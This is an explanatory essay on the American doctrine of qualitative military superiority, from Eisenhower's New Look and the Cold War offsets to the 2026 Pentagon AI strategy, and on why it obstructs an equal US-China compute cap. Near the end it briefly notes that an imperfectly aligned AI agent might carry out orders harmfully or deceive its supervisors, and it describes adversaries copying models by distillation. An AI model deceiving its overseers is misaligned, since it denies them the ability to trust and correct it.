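# The US doctrine of qualitative military superiority as an obstacle to AI compute parity

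## What do qualitative superiority and compute parity mean?

Qualitative military superiority means having better weapons, sensors, software and training than a rival, whatever the numbers on each side. American defence planners have relied on it since the 1950s, first against the larger armies of the Soviet bloc and now against China. Since 2014 they have expected the next advantage to come from artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The United States has several times as much compute as China.

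Some proposals for making AI safer would have the two countries agree on a compute cap, a limit on how much compute each may have or use. The simplest cap is an equal one, which would end the American lead in compute by treaty. Whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could accept that depends on why they want superiority and on what exactly would become equal.

### Offset, lead and dominance

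The American preference for military quality has no founding text, though writers often call it a doctrine. It is closer to a settled habit, seen in the strategies, budgets and speeches of administrations that otherwise agreed on little. It is separate from Israel's "qualitative military edge", which US law requires Washington to protect when it sells arms in the Middle East.

Officials use the same terms for three different aims. The first is an offset, which uses a technological advantage to cancel a rival's advantage of another kind, originally its larger forces. If a navy has 200 ships and its rival has 300, then by a crude calculation an offset only requires each of the 200 to be worth one and a half of the rival's. The second aim is to keep some lead, so that a country's equipment stays better than the rival's closest equivalent even when numbers are equal. The third is dominance, or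 overmatch, which is superiority large enough to win quickly against an equal or smaller force.

All of these appear within a few pages of the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The administration wants small numbers of very advanced platforms to defeat cheaper systems that an adversary fields at scale, which is an offset in the old sense. It wants "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI, which sounds like keeping some lead. Yet it lists undersea, space and AI together as priorities for "battlefield dominance", so the list doesn't show how far ahead in AI the United States is supposed to be.

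The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is no more consistent. In it, the administration credits the technology sector with giving the military "a qualitative edge", wants to win any war "quickly and decisively", and looks forward to "military dominance for future generations", but rejects global domination as an American goal. It also makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, ideally through overmatch. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, published two months later, mentioned neither Taiwan nor overmatch against China (Taipei Times, 2026).

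The language is most ambitious on AI. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to accelerate "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth listed AI computing among America's "core asymmetric advantages". Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, introducing the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, said that carrying it out was essential to dominance in air and space. Some of this is the administration's usual rhetoric. It also wants dominance in energy and finance, so the word alone is weak evidence of what the military thinks it needs.

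Equal compute would hurt some of these aims more than others. A military that only needs an offset might find it outside AI, in quieter submarines or better-trained crews. One that wants to stay ahead in AI would need better algorithms, better data or faster adoption. Dominance in AI is much harder to picture without an advantage in compute.

### Compute and its unit

Training makes an AI model. Chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or sorting satellite images. Both take a great deal of compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of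 OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

AI chips differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses each chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

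This comparison uses specifications on paper and leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it can understate or overstate how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export controls, and gave it about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought therefore count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* the analyst Aqib Zakaria judged it arguably better than the H100 for inference. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects them to deliver less in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. A treaty that measured compute in H100-equivalents would have both problems.

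### What would be equal?

Compute parity means roughly equal compute for the United States and China. That still leaves negotiators to decide what they are counting.

They could count a country's total stock of AI chips, whatever they are used for. This is the most demanding version. It would restrict companies such as Google and Microsoft far more than the Pentagon, because those companies own most of the hardware.

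The two sides could compare only their largest training runs and let each own as many chips as it liked. On this measure China is closer to parity than its total stock suggests. The largest run Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of Epoch AI's findings.

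If the chips at both sites ran at a third of their rated speed, a rough assumption, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a week and Horinger in three and a half months. So China could match the biggest known run with a small fraction of the hardware that American companies have, but it would be harder to do that while also running hundreds of experiments and serving many users. The gap in site size is also likely to widen. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The institute projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

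Or they could count only military use, meaning the compute that armed forces and intelligence agencies draw on, and leave commercial data centres alone. A defence ministry might find this limit the easiest to describe, but it would also be the hardest to check. The Department of War plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI, which means much of its compute will sit in facilities that also serve civilians. The same rented chip can be used to answer shoppers' questions in the morning and plan air strikes in the afternoon. Public estimates are little help here, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by company, and its China category covers firms based there but doesn't list the state or the army separately.

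### How much each side has

Published estimates of the total stock vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner. It starts from chip sales and uses company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports to assign the chips to buyers. The institute's newer count, launched in October 2026 and updated on 12 November, goes by location and uses customs records and China's domestic production. Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese users can reach, wherever those chips are. A separate Epoch AI forecast compares one year's output from the leading chip designer on each side.

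| What is counted | Period | China | United States | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner (Epoch AI, Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world compute | 71%, five largest owners only | About 14 to 1 |
| Chips by location (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | About 10% | 72% | About 7 to 1 |
| Chips within reach of Chinese users (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100-equivalents of 20 million | At most the other 17.2 million | At most 6 to 1 |
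| One year's output, Huawei and Nvidia (Epoch AI) | 2026 forecast | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | About 25 to 1 |

China looks small in the count by owner partly because that count omits smuggled chips, chips from China's lesser makers, and cloud compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggled chips are the biggest omission on Chinese soil. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on indictments, press investigations and some guesswork about undetected cases. The median is about a third of all the compute China had. Adding it to the count by owner raises China's share to 8 or 9% of the world total, close to the customs figure, so those two counts disagree less than they seem to.

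Counting by access raises China's share further, because Chinese companies rent perhaps a million H100-equivalents in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. Zakaria considers this the least certain part of the estimate, and the full range for China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The American figure in that row is also on the high side, since it counts all compute that China cannot access as American.

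Annual output covers one year, while the other counts cover a stock built up over years. The output figure also compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, and its 23 million H100-equivalents exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The figure is better evidence of direction, namely that China's share would fall if it had to rely on its own factories.

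Imports could reverse that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes at about the same speed as an H100, so that sale would roughly double the total compute that Zakaria estimates is within China's reach.

Even the world total of AI compute depends on the definition. About 20 million H100-equivalents had reached the market by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts working capacity at 16 million, assuming that chips start operating about three months after they are sold.

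A ratio of 7 to 1 in America's favour is the most sensible choice for later calculations, because it comes from a single method applied to both countries and counts chips where they physically are, which is where an inspector would have to look. The true ratio could easily be 5 or 10 to 1. At 7 to 1, an equal cap at China's present level would require the United States to cut its compute by about 86%. A cap at the American level would require no American cut at first and would let China grow sevenfold. A cap at the average of the two would mean an American cut of about 43% and a fourfold Chinese increase.

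Absolute numbers go out of date too quickly to be a good basis for such calculations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, about the same amount as all the AI chips inside China at the end of 2025.

### Why an equal cap is an unusual demand

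An offset makes up for a rival's advantage in numbers with an advantage in quality. If the rival has more tanks, for example, the United States builds better ones. A limit on numbers can still allow this, because two countries with the same number of bombers can compete to build better ones.

Militaries want compute because it can produce better models, which can improve targeting, planning, code-breaking and weapons design. An equal cap on chips would limit a countable item, as a cap on bombers does, but it would also give both sides the same supply of an input to future military quality. The United States could still try to get more out of each chip, but compute itself would no longer be one of the asymmetric advantages Hegseth wants to build on.

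The White House accepts in its science and technology strategy that mutual restraint can sometimes serve American interests, citing biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction stationed in space. A country that gives up those weapons can look to better technology to compensate. But American planners expect much of that better technology to come from compute, so a limit on compute would also limit their means of compensating.

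## Why did the United States come to rely on better weapons rather than more of them?

The United States first chose better weapons over more of them largely to save money. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and the main allies defending Western Europe. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead. When the Soviet Union built a comparable nuclear arsenal, the Pentagon turned to precision weapons, stealth aircraft and better surveillance.

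Pentagon officials now call these responses the First and Second Offsets. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) describe the labels as "ahistorical" in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study. Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a first offset. Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, and a few others did call their own strategy an offset, but the numbering caught on after 2014, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was promoting a third. A former senior intelligence official told the RAND historians that the "myth" of the first two helped Work to inspire people. The sequence therefore served partly to promote Work's strategy, but papers and testimony from the earlier periods show that officials then did reason in much this way.

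### Nuclear weapons instead of divisions

NSC 162/2 (National Security Council, 1953), the secret paper that set out Eisenhower's "New Look" policy, began with two problems, how to meet the Soviet threat and how to avoid seriously weakening the US economy in doing so. The federal government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion with tax rates near their Second World War peak. The council, a committee of the president's senior advisers, wanted enough strength to deter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost". It chose to emphasise the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", and in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

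The threat to destroy the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons was cheap because, unlike a conventional defence, it didn't have to grow when the Soviet army added divisions. The council admitted that the forces in Western Europe could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning the region. Those forces only had to make it clear that such an attack would start a nuclear war.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, didn't like this. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) meeting on 29 October, they wanted to soften the wording so that retaliation would be one emphasis among several. Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, thought it unwise to rely on retaliation alone. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey replied that the chiefs' wording would mean giving up on a radically new military policy. Eisenhower sided with Humphrey and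 refused to let the council's record of action mention the chiefs' dissent. Civilians who were worried about the budget therefore imposed the first offset on a reluctant military.

The council also foresaw that the policy would weaken once both countries reached "atomic plenty". Each could then devastate the other and neither would want to start a general war, so threatening one would do less to deter smaller attacks. By the end of the 1950s, critics inside and outside the government were making the same point. John F. Kennedy criticized the New Look before becoming president, then replaced it with Flexible Response, which gave presidents more options short of nuclear war.

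### Losing the nuclear lead

In the 1970s the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Rebecca Grant (2016), writing in *Air Force Magazine*, dates the tipping point to 1978, when the Soviet stockpile of 25,393 warheads passed the American total of 24,243. Analysts still argue about whether the two arsenals were equal, but American officials believed they were losing their advantage, and arms treaties were beginning to limit how far either side could respond by building more weapons.

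The war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973 made NATO's position look worse. Israel flew some of the best American aircraft and lost more than 100 of them in 18 days. NATO's air forces would have lasted only weeks at that rate, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that the two sides together lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. NATO could no longer assume that its aircraft would make up for its shortage of tanks, or that they would survive long enough to deliver nuclear weapons.

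Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, responded by asking for $4.2 billion for battlefield technology in the 1977 budget, almost 40% of the department's request for research and development. William Perry took over the work in 1977 under Brown. In *Perry on Precision Strike*, a speech given shortly before he stepped down as defence secretary, Perry (1997) recalled a Soviet advantage of about three to one in tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers. NATO could not conceivably enlarge its forces enough to match that. Perry therefore described using superior technology as a necessity and "no great leap of brilliance".

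Perry had made a more ambitious case to Congress in 1978. He argued that precision weapons would let the United States deter war without having to compete "tank for tank, missile for missile", and would move the competition to an area where it had "a fundamental long-term advantage". Andrew Marshall, one of the Pentagon's leading strategists, thought the cost of trying to keep up would also strain the Soviet economy. Export controls on advanced technology would make it even harder for the Soviet Union to match American weapons.

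### How the reconnaissance strike force would work

Perry and the Pentagon's planners called the result a "reconnaissance strike force". It combined precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and an intelligence and reconnaissance system to find the targets. Each part depended on the others. An accurate missile is little use against a tank that nobody has found or that has moved since it was spotted, and an aircraft can't deliver its weapons if air defences shoot it down first.

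Stealth aircraft could evade the air defences because their shapes and coatings send very little of a radar's signal back to it. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, came across a translated paper by the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate the radar reflections of certain shapes. Overholser realised that software could predict the reflections of a whole aircraft if it was built from those shapes. Lockheed wrote the first version of this software in less than six weeks. The resulting aircraft, the F-117, was slow, hard to manoeuvre and flew only at night. The Air Force saw little use for such a plane, and backed the project only after it was promised that the money would not come from its other programmes, especially the F-16 fighter.

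The clearest example of this approach is Assault Breaker, which DARPA began in 1978. Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons. The first would break open NATO's defences and the next would advance through the gap. A single NATO battalion might face 120 tanks within half an hour. Even if NATO could hold the first wave, it had little in reserve to meet the second. Assault Breaker was meant to destroy the second wave while it was still far behind the front. At the time, the only non-nuclear way to do that was to send pilots over it, through the kind of air defences that had done so much damage in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

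In GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), auditors from the General Accounting Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, described the sequence. Slightly simplified, it went like this:

1. An aircraft circles behind NATO's lines and scans enemy territory with a radar that can detect moving vehicles.
2. The aircraft sends its data to a ground station, which processes them and picks out possible targets.
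3. A commander decides what to attack, and a launcher on the ground fires a missile.
4. As the missile flies, the radar tracks both it and the tanks, and sends the missile updated positions.
5. Near the tanks, the missile releases a load of submunitions, which are small weapons that can find targets for themselves.
6. The submunitions search the ground, for instance for the heat of a tank's engine, and attack the tanks from above.

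The fourth step distinguishes this system from ordinary artillery. Moving tanks change position after the missile is launched, so the radar has to keep tracking them and the missile has to keep receiving updates. Pentagon officials believed that such a system could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to stop the second wave from exploiting a breakthrough.

### What the tests showed and what the forces received

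GAO was doubtful. The armed services estimated that even a minimum system, covering the fronts of two American corps, would cost about $5.3 billion. DARPA had not designed the test radar to distinguish armoured vehicles from less valuable ones, and the Soviet Union would certainly try to jam or destroy it. An Army study had already called the planned test conditions benign.

The missiles flew 14 times in 1981 and 1982, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, and relatively few of the flights went smoothly. The best result came at the end of 1982, after several failures, when a missile released five heat-seeking submunitions over five tanks and each scored a direct hit. But the tanks were standing still, and Van Atta and colleagues report that a radar on the ground stood in for the airborne one. A rival submunition called Skeet, which fires a metal penetrator at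 a tank from above, hit nothing in the final tests. DARPA had shown that the main pieces could work, but not that they would work together against a moving army that was shooting back.

The Pentagon never fielded the complete system. The Army would have had to depend on an Air Force radar to find its targets, and the Air Force preferred to attack those targets itself. The missiles would also have competed for money with the tanks and fighters the two services were buying. In 1984 their chiefs of staff agreed to share a radar aircraft and develop separate missiles.

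Some parts of the programme succeeded on their own. The radar aircraft became JSTARS, and two of them, still in development, flew 49 combat sorties in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's missile became ATACMS, and the Army fired 32 of them in that war at air defence sites, supply sites, artillery positions and bridges. They carried a warhead for soft targets rather than the tank-hunting submunitions that had been the point of the programme. The Army received a few missiles with such submunitions in 2002, and the Pentagon cancelled that version in 2003. Skeet did better than its test results suggested and became a weapon that the Air Force drops from aircraft. DARPA's own history, *Assault Breaker*, also lists the Global Hawk drone among the programme's successful descendants.

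Although respectable for a research programme, this record was poor for a plan to stop the Soviet army. As late as 2003, JSTARS could not send updated target positions to a missile in flight, the step that mattered most against moving tanks. Stealth was more successful, partly because it needed less cooperation. The Air Force had 59 F-117s by the end of the Cold War.

Assault Breaker may still have helped deter the Soviet Union. War on the Rocks credits it with persuading Nikolai Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, to recommend a pause in buying weapons. Work liked to tell a similar story, repeated by Grant, in which the Soviet General Staff modelled the new American weapons in 1984, concluded that they could do as much damage as tactical nuclear weapons, and decided that the game was over. If that is right, the second offset worked as a deterrent before most of it existed. But Work was promoting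 a third offset when he told the story, and nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

No one knows whether the weapons would have stopped an invasion. Gentile and colleagues note that neither offset was tested against the Warsaw Pact, because it never attacked. Tomes (2015) generally admires the strategy in *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth*, but also finds it unclear whether it would have succeeded. The historical case for offsets therefore depends heavily on what Soviet planners believed and on a war against a different enemy.

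### The critics and the Gulf War

Many people at the time thought the Pentagon was buying the wrong things. The journalist James Fallows published a well-known critique of its weapons policy, *National Defense*, in 1981. Others, including the strategist Edward Luttwak, complained that American officers were so absorbed in technology that they neglected strategy and generalship. According to Perry, critics of the offset objected that the new technology would be ineffective in the confusion of combat and too complicated for ordinary soldiers to operate and maintain.

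Perry answered that critics had underestimated both the technology and the soldiers, and he cited the Gulf War as evidence. An American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks, with few losses. It used much of the equipment that the Pentagon had developed to fight the Warsaw Pact, and most of Iraq's weapons were Soviet. The victory is good evidence against the objection that soldiers could not operate the equipment.

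The victory over Iraq is weaker evidence against the first. Historians still dispute how much of it was due to technology, and Rochlin and Demchak cautioned that the complex weapons worked because Iraq hardly interfered with the systems supporting them. The Soviet Union would have attacked the radar aircraft and data links from the first day, as GAO had expected.

The argument was still going in 1997, after the GAO had questioned in another report whether precision weapons were worth the money. The GAO reasoned that unguided bombs had been more important in the Gulf because the coalition dropped far more of them and each one cost less. Perry replied that the right measure was targets destroyed, not bombs dropped. He was right, and precision weapons also put fewer pilots and civilians at risk. But his argument only settles which bomb to use once an air force can reach its targets.

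### From offset to dominance

The Gulf War also changed what the Pentagon wanted from its technology. The Pentagon had developed these weapons to fight an enemy with three times its numbers, but used them against one with roughly equal numbers. As Perry described it, the result was much more than an offset, and the United States could now win "quickly, decisively, and with remarkably few casualties".

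Officials liked this and made it the new aim. "Today, we don't call it the offset strategy," Perry told the audience in 1997, giving the new name as "force dominance". The likely opponents were now Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Their forces were about as numerous as those the United States would send, and the Pentagon wanted to dominate them as it had dominated Iraq. Perry expected dominance to remain the "touchstone" of the Pentagon's planning for years to come.

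The same weapons could serve an offset or dominance, but only an offset has a stopping point. Planners facing a three-to-one disadvantage could aim for weapons worth about three Soviet ones each, and have some idea of when they had enough. An agreement could also reduce the need for superiority. If the Soviet Union had cut its armour to NATO's level, most of the original reason for the offset would have disappeared.

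A country that seeks dominance has no obvious point at which wars are short enough or casualties low enough, so more superiority is always better. Whenever the opponent improves, the United States has to improve too to keep the same margin. A country that only wanted to offset an opponent's larger numbers might tolerate an agreement that made the two sides equal in both quality and quantity, but a country that wants dominance would have to give up its aim.

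The change was less abrupt than Perry made it sound. In 1953 the National Security Council wanted research to ensure "superiority in quantity and quality of weapons systems", and in his 1978 testimony Perry looked forward to a lasting advantage, not just a balance. During the Cold War, though, planners had a particular enemy whose tanks they could count. Gentile and colleagues observe that the Pentagon of the 1990s had no such challenge to plan against. It treated advanced technology as preparation for a wide range of threats, which made it even harder to say how much was enough.

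Dominance was also fairly cheap in the 1990s, because the countries on Perry's list were poor or isolated. It is harder to maintain over China. The administration's recent strategies call for overmatch in the Taiwan Strait and dominance in AI. The Pentagon adopted this aim after beating Iraq, but China is more like the Soviet Union, the rival that had made an offset necessary.

Perry also pointed out that in the 1970s the Pentagon had developed the technology behind the first cruise missiles itself. By 1997 much of the technology it needed was advancing in the commercial market, and its new challenge was to find that technology and turn it into dominance.

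## How did AI become the basis of American military plans?

For two decades after the Gulf War, the Pentagon fought, or prepared to fight, much weaker opponents. Meanwhile, China and Russia acquired long-range missiles and air defences that would make it much harder for American forces to operate near either country. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative, which was to include a Third Offset Strategy. The idea came from Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, and the technologies Work talked about most were AI and the autonomous machines it makes possible.

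### The problem of distance

The United States expects to fight overseas, so it has to bring aircraft, ships and troops close to the enemy before they are much use. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) reported that China had more guided missiles and nearly a continent to hide them in, and that Russia could assemble more tanks and air defences near its own borders than NATO could. The Pentagon called this problem "anti-access/area denial". It threatened the precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s in particular, because aircraft have to get within range to use them.

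Supporters of the Third Offset hoped that long-range aircraft could release swarms of intelligent drones to make up for a local shortage of missiles or tanks. In one demonstration, a hundred tiny Perdix drones worked together on reconnaissance missions. Supporters also hoped that AI would help commanders decide faster when many missiles were coming at them. Hasik pointed out that commanders would still have a limited number of interceptors, each often costing more than the missile it stops.

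Work had been thinking about a new offset since 2012, when he was under secretary of the Navy. In autumn 2014, as deputy defence secretary, he set up two groups, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and the less formal Breakfast Club, to push the idea through the department. Work wanted new ways of fighting as well as new equipment. He also wanted the government to treat China and Russia as competitors, and in a crisis as enemies. Gentile and colleagues recall that this view was still "somewhat heretical" in 2014, when the government officially hoped to make partners of them.

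### What was different from the earlier offsets

Eisenhower and Perry had both wanted to make up for an opponent's larger army. Gentile and colleagues point out that Work instead aimed to counter particular Chinese and Russian capabilities. The aims overlap, since a missile force is dangerous partly because of its size, and Hasik still listed numbers among the advantages to be offset. But planners no longer had a single ratio to offset, like the three-to-one disadvantage in tanks that Perry faced.

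The Third Offset was also less clearly aimed at an offset. Gentile and colleagues write that Work wanted to offset the Chinese and Russian improvements, or to "create an overmatch", as if these were the same goal. Much of the strategy's ambition came from the 1990s, though its name came from the Cold War.

It also depended on different suppliers. By 2014 the commercial shift that Perry had noticed in 1997 had gone further, and most of the new technology came from private firms. Many of those firms were in Silicon Valley and not especially interested in selling to the military. Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in 2015, set up the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, with offices in several technology hubs, to find useful products and get them into the forces faster. But other countries can often buy commercial technology too.

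### Could AI be a lasting American advantage?

One of the main objections from Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, was that a real offset needs a technology in which the United States excels and China cannot. American software companies were very competitive, but Work himself admitted that a technological lead would be harder to keep than in the last century, because China and Russia were part of the world economy and could get the same commercial technology as American firms.

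Hasik also worried that a new technology might erode the leading power's own advantage. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made all earlier battleships obsolete. Most of the important ones were British, so Germany gained some hope of catching up. By the same reasoning, if AI made aircraft carriers and stealth bombers less important, the United States would lose more than China would. Hasik thought the Pentagon might do better with technology it already had, such as stealth, or with lasers that could shoot down missiles cheaply. But he conceded that the planners of the 1970s had also bet on immature technology and had succeeded.

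Work answered that offsets "are not about technology per se". They also need new operating concepts and organisations, which a rival doesn't get by buying the same software. This is a reasonable answer. Assault Breaker, for example, failed partly because the Army and Air Force would not work together. But Hasik doubted that the Pentagon was acting on this idea. Work had talked almost exclusively about AI and autonomy in a speech in Brussels in April 2016, and Hasik could find little sign of the organisational changes.

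Some later events support Hasik. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the public models those systems depend on. The method, called distillation, is to ask a model many questions and train another model on its answers. The White House has accused groups based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). The newspaper also cites a New York Times report that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade alarmed the Pentagon, which judged itself to be behind.

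Hardware may provide a more lasting advantage than software. Anyone who has copied a model can make as many more copies as they like, but each AI chip has to be made in a factory. If Hasik is right about software, the American lead in compute becomes more important to the Pentagon's plans, and a treaty that removed that lead would be harder to accept.

### From Project Maven to the 2024 memorandum

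The first well-known product of this effort was Project Maven. Surveillance drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 Work created a team to build software that would sort through it. The project gave the Pentagon a practical use for commercial AI while the larger ideas about autonomous weapons were still at the demonstration stage.

Work left that summer, but the department kept pursuing his ideas. In the 2018 National Defense Strategy, Defense Secretary James Mattis made competition with China and Russia the department's main concern, ahead of terrorism, and committed it to investing broadly in AI and autonomy, including commercial breakthroughs. Gentile and colleagues consider this strategy the best evidence of Work's success, though they concede that he may not have directly caused the change. They thought it was too early to say whether the Third Offset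 had offset any Chinese or Russian weapons. Their history relies heavily on interviews with participants, who had some reason to view the effort favorably.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) announced the department's own AI strategy in February 2019, a day after President Trump's executive order on AI.

President Joe Biden went further in October 2024 with a National Security Memorandum on AI, which covered the intelligence agencies as well as the military. Biden directed them to adopt the most advanced commercial models and to make it easier for AI companies to sell to the government. A framework issued with the memorandum set limits. For example, agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact uses and could not use AI to remove human control over a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's officials argued that clear rules would speed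 up adoption because people would know what they were allowed to do.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the AI provisions that the House and Senate armed services committees wrote for the 2026 defence authorisation bill. The committees told the defence secretary to adopt commercial AI, but also to develop rules for governing it and set up teams to assess the models.

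### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth took a different view of rules in the AI strategy he signed in January 2026. The six-page memorandum's main message to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders is to hurry.

Hegseth listed five "core asymmetric advantages": AI computing, model innovation, entrepreneurial dynamism, capital markets, and operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations. A treaty on chips would directly limit only computing, though it would affect some of the others. For example, investors might put less money into American AI companies if those companies could not buy more hardware. The treaty would not affect the operational data, which Hegseth considered the one thing no other military could replicate.

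Hegseth promised "substantial resources" to expand the department's access to compute, from large data centres to small computers in the field. He also called for technical standards for new secure data centres, and for the military to use the scientific computing platform that the administration is building under its Genesis Mission programme. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes this as a "major expansion". But the memorandum includes no target for the number of chips and no ratio to maintain over a rival, at least outside its classified annexes, and it doesn't mention China. Hegseth assumed that the United States had more compute than its rivals and told the department to use it.

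The memorandum also lists seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader, with first demonstrations due within six months:

- **Swarm Forge** brings elite military units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target.
- **Ender's Foundry** improves military simulations and speeds up the exchange of lessons between simulations, developers and forces in the field.
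- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence, such as information about a foreign weapon, into new American weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is supposed to replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a description that leaves a lot unexplained.
- **GenAI.mil** gives leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build AI agents quickly and securely for administrative work.

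Judging by these descriptions, most of the projects involve running models rather than training new ones. The companies would do most of the training, and the Pentagon would mainly need enough compute for inference.

Hegseth wanted the newest models in particular, an aim he called "AI Model Parity". The term means that troops should have the same models as the public, and doesn't refer to parity between countries. He ordered the department's AI office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Even if the office meets that deadline, a foreign user who gets round a company's restrictions could have a new model a month before American troops do. The military's advantage would have to come from how it used the model, from its own data, or from being able to run more copies.

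In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the sentence most relevant to a treaty. He didn't define alignment, but in AI research it means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned agent might carry out an order in a harmful way that nobody wanted, or deceive the people supervising it.

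Fear of such failures is one of the main reasons for proposing a compute cap. Hegseth did not deny that they could happen, but he ranked them below the danger of falling behind. Several of his orders suggest that this was more than rhetoric. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and threatened to review the funding of military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. An official who followed these instructions would find it hard to argue for a treaty that slowed American AI to make it safer.

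The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon published two weeks later, focuses much less on AI. Its priorities are defending the American homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more and rebuilding the defence industry. It mentions AI mainly as a new technology to adopt while rebuilding the industry. This suggests that the January memorandum covers only part of what the department wants. AI is central to the department's plans for new technology, but its overall strategy also depends on factories, allies and ordinary weapons.

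### What the Pentagon has delivered

GenAI.mil has the clearest results, although it opened in December 2025, a month before Hegseth made it one of the seven projects. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, reported that more than 1.4 million people had used the platform in its first five months and had entered over 65 million prompts (Michael, 2026, *Science and Technology Posture*). These users make up nearly half of the department's staff, but they averaged only about 46 prompts each, or roughly two a week. Many of them were probably trying it out.

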